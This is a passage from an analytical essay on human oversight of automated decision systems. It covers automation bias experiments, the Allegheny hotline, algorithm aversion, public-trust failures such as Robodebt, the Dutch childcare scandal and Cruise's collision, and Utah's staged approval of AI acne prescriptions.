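Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the machine's errors are missed infections, the reviewer's are needless appointments, and a missed infection does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9. Even the distrustful reviewer would then do far more good than harm. This is a reason to let reviewers overrule a machine more easily in the safer direction. For example, a nurse could be allowed to book an appointment that the rash app had not recommended, but not to cancel one that it had.

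### Automation bias

Because of automation bias, reviewers often catch fewer errors than one would expect from their skill. They miss problems that the machine didn't flag (omission errors) and follow wrong instructions that other information contradicts (commission errors).

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a 1990s experiment that measured both. She and her colleagues had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges for dangerous readings, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that gave instructions on when and how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for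 another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not mention, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map.

On average, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed it when it was wrong, so warning reviewers that a system is fallible may not help much.

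The aid still improved the students' overall score, from 83.68 to 88.67 out of 100. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events, it would have lowered their score.

Working in pairs didn't help students notice what the aid had missed. Professional pilots can also rely too much on automated aids. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft. In one simulator test, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they had said in interviews that they would only reduce its power.

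Results from more recent experiments differ on how large the problem is. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 study with some of the worst results. In that study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

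Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with advice from AI. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25% only 67 times. It corrected 29 wrong judgements and reversed 38 right ones, though this count leaves out estimates that improved without crossing the threshold. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow bad advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

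The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, which look much worse, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, the automation bias rate was below 10% in both groups.

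The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Better AI can also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect version.

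Many experiments may exaggerate the problem because their participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, do tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing the kind of work they normally do. Expertise probably helps, but the radiologists were also experts doing their normal work.

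### A hotline where staff overruled the machine

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records about the family. Some high-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

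The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the software wrong data, often a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the software would have given with the right data.

Staff investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that shouldn't have had the label. They were better at spotting errors when the score was too low. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the cases scored too low for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to be worried.

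Staff took some account of the software. They investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label after it was introduced, up from 58% of the cases that would have qualified before.

The staff had information that the software lacked. They had heard the call, and a caller may describe a frightened child in a way that no database records. They could also look up the family's records themselves, which were correct even when the software had read them as zeros. And they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. A doctor reviewing the rash app would be in a similar position if she could examine the patient's arm and ask how long it had itched. If she saw only the same blurry photograph as the app and the words "probably eczema", she would be much less likely to notice a mistake.

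The study has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the software should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Most scores were close to what they should have been. Staff also went ahead with most of the investigations that were mistakenly labeled mandatory.

The staff also seem to have worked around the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff might have noticed it if the software had shown the information behind each score. An agency that relies on reviewers should look for patterns in what they overrule, because a single reviewer is unlikely to see enough cases to recognise a fault.

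### What happens when people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they examined. They measured performance differences in standard deviations so they could compare very different tasks.

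People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The first result is a good reason to give a doctor an AI system. Anyone adding a human reviewer to an existing AI system needs to know whether the two together do better than the system alone, and that depended on who was better at the task. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

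One of the experiments, which used the same design for three tasks, shows both outcomes. On two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, so it would make 270 mistakes in 1,000 cases. On the hotel reviews, people alone would make 450 mistakes and people with AI would make 310, which is 40 more than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone would make 190 mistakes and people with AI would make 100, which is 170 fewer than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

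In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a review of experiments on generative AI. AI agents conduct and update the review, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The pattern is similar, with people using AI doing 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The problem therefore persists with newer AI, though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

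Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. A nurse who asks about symptoms while the app analyzes the photograph adds information, but she may add very little by just looking at the same photograph.

These averages are weaker evidence about rare breakdowns, such as the fault at the hotline. Suppose a reviewer normally adds 5 mistakes to every 1,000 decisions but would prevent 400 if the software broke down. She would reduce total mistakes if breakdowns affected more than about 1 in 80 batches of 1,000 decisions. It can therefore be sensible to keep reviewers who slightly lower accuracy on ordinary days, provided they would notice a breakdown.

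### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence indicates they can't.

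Much of the evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule their software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Training and explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice.

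One of Green's examples of such cover is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

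Some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. This could easily lead to more errors. If a machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its reviewers overrule 50 decisions to show their independence, they must overturn at least 40 correct ones. Even if they caught all 10 mistakes, the number of errors would rise from 10 to 40. Green advises agencies that expect to overrule their software often to improve it or stop using it.

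The Allegheny hotline, which Green cites as an exception, is the most direct counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It shows that trained staff with their own information can catch some of a machine's mistakes, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. Review also has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant can show an official payslips that the software never had, and she may want a hearing even if it doesn't change the result. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement, but points out that many people lack the time or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the decision may harm them before a review takes place.

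Neither reply justifies requiring a reviewer without considering what she can do. The hotline is a good argument for Green's proposal that agencies first produce evidence of what reviewers can do. Another agency could use the county's software and similar reviewers but get much worse results because it didn't let the reviewers see the records.

### How the reviewer's role affects perceived fairness

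If human reviewers reassure people, an agency has a reason to appoint them even if they catch few mistakes. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested how reassuring reviewers are, using a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who let out their homes, they showed 223 others a description of such a system. In one version, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter, while in the other it flagged suspicious homes and a civil servant evaluated its output before making that decision.

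People who read about the civil servant rated the decision-maker as more able, honest and benevolent, and the process as fairer. Their average benevolence rating for the city was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 among people who didn't read about the civil servant.

Two earlier studies found no clear benefit from adding a person to supervise the AI's decisions, or only the ones it was unsure about. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because their civil servant made the decision. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the two roles directly, and they also measured people's opinions differently from the earlier studies.

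The ratings seem to reflect what people assumed about the civil servant. Participants who thought the decision-maker was able and honest gave higher fairness scores, but they weren't told how many mistakes the civil servant caught. They would presumably have been just as reassured by a civil servant who approved everything, which is the false sense of security Green warns about.

### Losing the ability to check

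Human review that works well now may get worse over time. The hotline staff had learned to assess families before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation can lose the ability to verify automated work even when no one is careless.

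In Gan and Gan's model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Staff lose skill without practice, and practice costs money because people work more slowly than machines. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to find while it is working, so practice is worth less to the organisation, which pays for less of it. Gan and Gan assume that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error. They then simulate what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

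| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, so they show how the mechanism could work, not how large the effect is in practice. The best checker is still worth having on average, because over a long period that includes failures, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the worst checker. But if the organisation has told the public that its staff will take over when the machine fails, those staff will catch only about one error in five on the first day of a failure.

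Retraining staff after the checker fails takes too long to help at first. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and retraining takes four months to have any effect. To still have enough skill in the fourth month, they would need about 1.37 times the required amount (1/0.9³) when the checker failed.

There is some evidence that people's skills fade when they rely on automation. After several centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors found growths in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan note that this was an observational study, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports a study in which pilots who relied heavily on automation could lose the thinking skills they needed in unexpected situations.

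Some industries require workers to stay in practice. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Licensed reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. Few organisations that rely on people to check AI have comparable rules, although the EU's AI Act requires them to assign oversight to competent people.

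Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors among cases that somebody has already checked, then asking staff to find them without the automated checker. The test should also include cases without errors, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. With 100 planted errors, the detection rate would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches three-quarters of errors from one that catches a fifth.

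## What a visible failure does to public trust

When a reviewer misses a machine's mistake, the public may learn of it later from a journalist, a court case or a crash. Psychologists have studied a much smaller case, in which a person sees a machine make mistakes and then decides whether to keep using it.

### Rejecting a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the five best-known experiments. In the largest, 1,036 people recruited online forecast how American states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They could use facts such as a state's population and its number of major airports. A statistical model using the same facts was wrong by about 4 places on average, while the participants were wrong by about 8.

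The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups first had ten practice rounds, in which they saw their own results, the model's results, or both. The fourth had no practice rounds. Everyone then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would determine a bonus of up to $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, reports how many people in each group chose the model.

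| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) | 46% |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) | 40% |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) | 56% |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 58% |

Overall, 57% of people who had seen the model perform rejected it, compared with 43% of those who had not. Most people who saw both the model's results and their own had seen the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Rejecting the model cost participants money, since its forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $0.49 and their own $0.30. Seeing their own larger mistakes had no clear effect on what people chose.

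Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. People who hadn't seen the model perform expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15. Watching the model made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. Participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy, but practice didn't discourage them from using their own forecasts in the same way.

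In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' scores on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Among people who could change the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could change them by up to 2 and 47% of those who could not change them at all.

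People who chose the adjustable model did better because they mostly left its forecasts alone. Being able to adjust the model also kept them from losing confidence in it after it made mistakes. This is good news for anyone with an accurate model that people won't use, but more worrying if the model is bad, since a nearly useless control could make people accept a bad model too.

### When people prefer the machine

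Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guess. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The results were similar when people forecast how songs would rank in the charts and whether two strangers would be attracted to each other. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

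The two sets of results are compatible. Nobody in these experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments also tended to choose the model if they hadn't seen anyone's results. Many people seem to start out favourable to an algorithm and change their minds when they see it fail.

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Lu and colleagues, combines 163 studies of 82,078 people. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), finds a small average aversion to AI among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of responses to a human would be more favourable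 than the average response to AI. The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years.

We can learn little from these averages about how people react to a failure. Experiments from 2026 test this more directly and don't support a simple rule that people forgive humans but not machines.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an advisor, either a language model or another participant. People learned the right answer after each of four conversations. On a fifth question, 90% followed a language model that had been right every time, compared with 55% if it had been wrong twice. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. Mistakes reduced the language model's influence much more, but a model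 that had been wrong twice still persuaded about as many people as a human who had been right every time.

That larger fall may have little to do with people's attitudes to machines. The researchers didn't tell participants who was advising them, and about half of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. They followed the advice about equally often either way. The language model wrote much longer messages and was more persuasive from the start, so its influence had more room to fall.

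In another of their experiments, only some participants learned the right answers and so could see when the model failed. Failures reduced trust only in that group. Among the other participants, 48% followed a model that had always been wrong and 38% followed one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance.

How obvious a mistake is may matter too. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, including a direct replication of an influential earlier study. People avoided an algorithm more after a mistake they could confidently recognise than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. They reacted in much the same way when another person made a blatant mistake.

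People can also react too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it was asked for. Participants then bid to use it on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. People who expected the same success rate and cared only about their average winnings would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between the lowest and highest failure rates, the average bid fell by 6 cents while the tool's expected value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Failures on easy diagrams didn't put people off significantly more than failures on hard ones, perhaps because both were equally easy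 to see.

People trust an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, an effect called algorithm aversion. The size of the drop depends on what they expected, how obvious the mistake was and whether they can still intervene.

### Whether machines deserve a higher standard

If a machine makes half as many mistakes as people do, anyone who rejects it after seeing one mistake and relies on people instead will face twice as many. This is the simplest argument against holding machines to a higher standard. Rejecting the algorithm cost participants in the airline experiment about 20 cents, but in medicine or on the roads it could lead to deaths. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, warn that officials who want to use algorithms might face serious public resistance, even though algorithms generally outperform people.

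However, the average error rate leaves out some things that matter, including the fact that every copy of a program has the same faults. Imagine doctors who each miss 2% of dangerous rashes, and an app that misses 1%. If a patient sees two doctors whose mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the rash about 4 times in 10,000. If she goes to two clinics that use the app, both will miss it 100 times in 10,000, because the app makes the same mistake on the same photograph. Real doctors find many of the same cases difficult, so their advantage would be smaller, but a second opinion is still worth more when it comes from a different source.

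People are right to learn more from a machine's mistake than from a person's. If a robotaxi runs a red light, every car in its fleet may have the same fault, whereas one driver's mistake is almost no evidence about other drivers. The robotaxi's fault is also easier to fix than a fault in human drivers, since one update can reach every car, but people have to believe that the company will find and fix it.

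When a self-driving car brakes too late in fog, people can guess when it might happen again. But a senseless mistake, such as driving into wet concrete, may make them suspect that the car doesn't recognise things they had taken for granted, and that its good test results won't carry over to other situations. This inference is fair when little is known about the car, but much weaker after a long record of safe driving. Human drivers also do senseless things, such as driving home drunk.

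People have good reason to complain that nobody will answer for a machine's mistake, but greater accuracy would not fix this. If a car were made ten times safer, a cyclist it injured would still have nobody to sue. She needs a law that makes the company liable, and such a law would weaken the case for demanding extra accuracy.

A higher standard seems sensible for a new system whose faults nobody has identified, especially if one organisation will use it on everyone. That standard becomes harder to defend as the system's record grows. However, the failures that have most damaged public trust in automated decisions were not rare mistakes by good systems.

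### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a claimant earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used software to compare the income claimants had reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the claimant didn't supply old payslips or other records, the scheme often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

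For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights she claimed.

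The arithmetic was correct, but testing the method on a few casual workers with known payslips would have shown that it was wrong. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts this way.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. Two mothers told a later royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. Claimants and journalists began exposing the errors in late 2016, and a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in 2017 that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal his rulings or change the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, after a claimant took it to the Federal Court. It stopped relying on averaging alone, and later promised refunds and agreed to pay compensation.

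The royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

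The model selected whom to investigate, but people and the law caused most of the damage afterwards. Under the authority's strict reading of the rules, a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid her own share of €500 might have to return the whole €10,000. Families lost their homes and savings. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families into this process, but the process would still have been unfair.

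In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, advised it in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of those parents in August 2017, but the public did not learn of the memo until 2020. By then, parents, their lawyer, two journalists and a few members of parliament had uncovered much of the story through persistent work, often from heavily redacted files.

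The authority stopped using the model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the scandal an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to first place in the election two months later and remained in office, so a scandal can destroy the trust of the people it harms without deciding how other people vote.

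### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

There had been warnings about the company, though not about this fault. Firefighters had complained that Cruise cars got in their way, and in August the DMV, California's vehicle regulator, had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

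Cruise's first public account described the human driver's collision and the braking, but not the dragging. The next day, its staff played a video in meetings with regulators without mentioning the dragging aloud. The DMV said the video it saw ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown all of it. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It also thought internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video clearly.

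The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

### The error and the concealment

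The evidence doesn't quite show that the cover-up did more damage to Cruise than the crash did. The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It acted only after learning about the dragging, but that was also when it learned how serious the fault was, so it might have suspended an honest company as well.

An earlier crash suggests that an error alone can be enough. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The police released video of the crash within days, and the governor suspended Uber's tests in the state about a week after her death. But Herzberg died and the woman in San Francisco survived, so this comparison can't measure the effect of concealment either.

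Concealing a failure lets the harm continue. Robodebt ran for more than four years after lawyers had identified its central problem, and most of its victims received their debts during that time. The Post Office's defence of Horizon similarly prolonged the harm to sub-postmasters.

A faulty calculation gives people reason to doubt the software, but if officials knew about the fault and hid it, people also have reason to doubt everything else the agency says, including its assurance that the replacement works. In their review of earlier research, Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, note that an explanation can help repair trust after a failure of competence, while a failure of integrity calls for a different approach. That seems right, because an explanation is only useful if people believe the person giving it.

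### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

One accident can reduce public support for a whole technology, as happened with nuclear power. After a tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, WIN-Gallup asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear power and the view they had held before the accident. Support fell from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. The size of the fall is uncertain because people had to recall their earlier views. Germany closed its older reactors almost at once and decided to phase out the rest.

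The plant's owner, TEPCO, also concealed information. It admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, and in 2016 to having delayed using the word "meltdown" in 2011. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

Genetically modified food has met strong opposition without any comparable accident. In surveys Pew published in 2015, 88% of American scientists said it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. In Britain, a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes sold well after its launch in 1996, but supermarkets withdrew it a few years later as opposition grew. Ministers had long told the British public that beef was safe, and people had just learned that it had probably given some of them a fatal brain disease. Their distrust of official assurances about beef may have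 spread to modified food, though people also had other objections to modified crops.

Neither nuclear power nor genetically modified food is a close match for automated decisions. A reactor accident can force towns to evacuate, which a faulty benefits program can't do. Shoppers could easily avoid modified food and saw few benefits from it, whereas many people find AI useful every day. Automated decision systems also range from line calls in sports to parole decisions, so a failure in one may have little effect on trust in the others. Still, the comparison suggests that an absence of accidents won't earn people's trust by itself, and that past deceptions can affect how people receive a new technology.

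### Whether trust comes back

In the laboratory, trust can recover quickly. Han and Ko followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single error by the AI advisor reduced trust substantially, but explanations given afterwards restored it, and there was some evidence that it rose above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people often avoid algorithms because they wrongly assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people less likely to avoid it.

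This is useful to a company that has fixed a fault, but it could be just as useful to one that hasn't, since people can't tell from a good explanation whether the software has changed. The stakes in these studies were also tiny compared with losing a house.

Recovery outside the laboratory has been slower and harder to explain. An *Asahi Shimbun* poll in February 2023 found that 51% of Japanese people supported restarting the country's idle reactors, the first majority in its polls since the accident nearly 12 years earlier. The poll followed a sharp rise in energy prices, so people may have decided they needed nuclear power without trusting its operators any more than before.

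Trust in driverless cars may have recovered faster, or fallen less to begin with. In the American Automobile Association's annual surveys, the share of drivers who said they were afraid of riding in a self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise collision. It was 66% in early 2024, after the collision, and 61% a year later. Perhaps fear would have fallen further in 2024 without the crash, but the surveys show no sign of a national collapse in trust. Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight months after Cruise left the same streets.

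## How the need for trust has shaped systems in use

An organisation that can't fully verify an automated system can still release it in stages, have it work beside a professional, use it only for disputed decisions, or tell people about it and let them appeal. Some of these arrangements prevent mistakes, while others mainly make people more willing to accept the system.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

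On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering adults in Utah acne prescriptions written without a doctor. Patients fill in their medical history and scan their faces with an app. The software scores the acne, picks from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah waived its licensed-prescriber requirement for the one-year pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the cost at about $5 a month for the app and $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

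Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The software may not do as well with real patients, so Utah is reducing doctors' role in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes.

| Patients | Who decides | What physicians check |
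|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians, who must both approve | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | The app | Every prescription, afterwards, at least weekly |
| After the 500th | The app | At least 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events. It must also catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should prevent it from prescribing. The state must then approve the move in writing. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

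If the app made no serious errors in 100 patients, the failure-free bound explained earlier would put its serious error rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients the bound falls to 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. Rare harms could still go undetected, because an app that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the 500.

The agreement target is looser. The app could pass the first stage with five disagreements in 100, a result that could occur even if the true disagreement rate were about 10%. Some disagreements won't be the app's mistakes, since doctors also disagree with each other. But physicians may agree with the app too readily if they see its choice before making their own, so Utah would learn more if they chose a treatment first.

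The rule on hard stops is strict, but 500 patients may be too few to test it well. If one patient in 50 has a condition that should stop the app, the first 500 would include about ten such patients. Catching all ten would show only that the app misses fewer than about 26% of them. An inspector can check a simple rule, such as no patients under 18, by examining the software. The rule against treating severe acne is harder to check because it depends on how the app assesses a patient's face.

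The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, so these numbers are less worrying than they would be for a powerful drug. The app is not allowed to prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. That restriction probably protects patients more than the staged review does, and it applies from the first patient.

Staging also takes physicians' time, though mostly at the start. With one prescription per patient, the first 500 patients need 600 reviews, and the next 500 might need about 50. Reviewing fewer prescriptions makes rare problems harder to find. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were seriously wrong, a random 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Over three such months, the chance would rise to 79%.

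Utah had already tried staged release with Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions doctors have already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state continued the pilot but has since removed two drugs from the pilot's list.

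It also changed the conditions for moving to lighter supervision. Originally, all the drugs could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. This is an improvement because a total of 250 might include only ten from a less common group, and ten good results are weak evidence about that group.

About three months into that pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But medical practitioners were still authorising every renewal, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits. The record is therefore evidence that the AI was safe when a practitioner checked every renewal, but weaker evidence of how it would perform alone.

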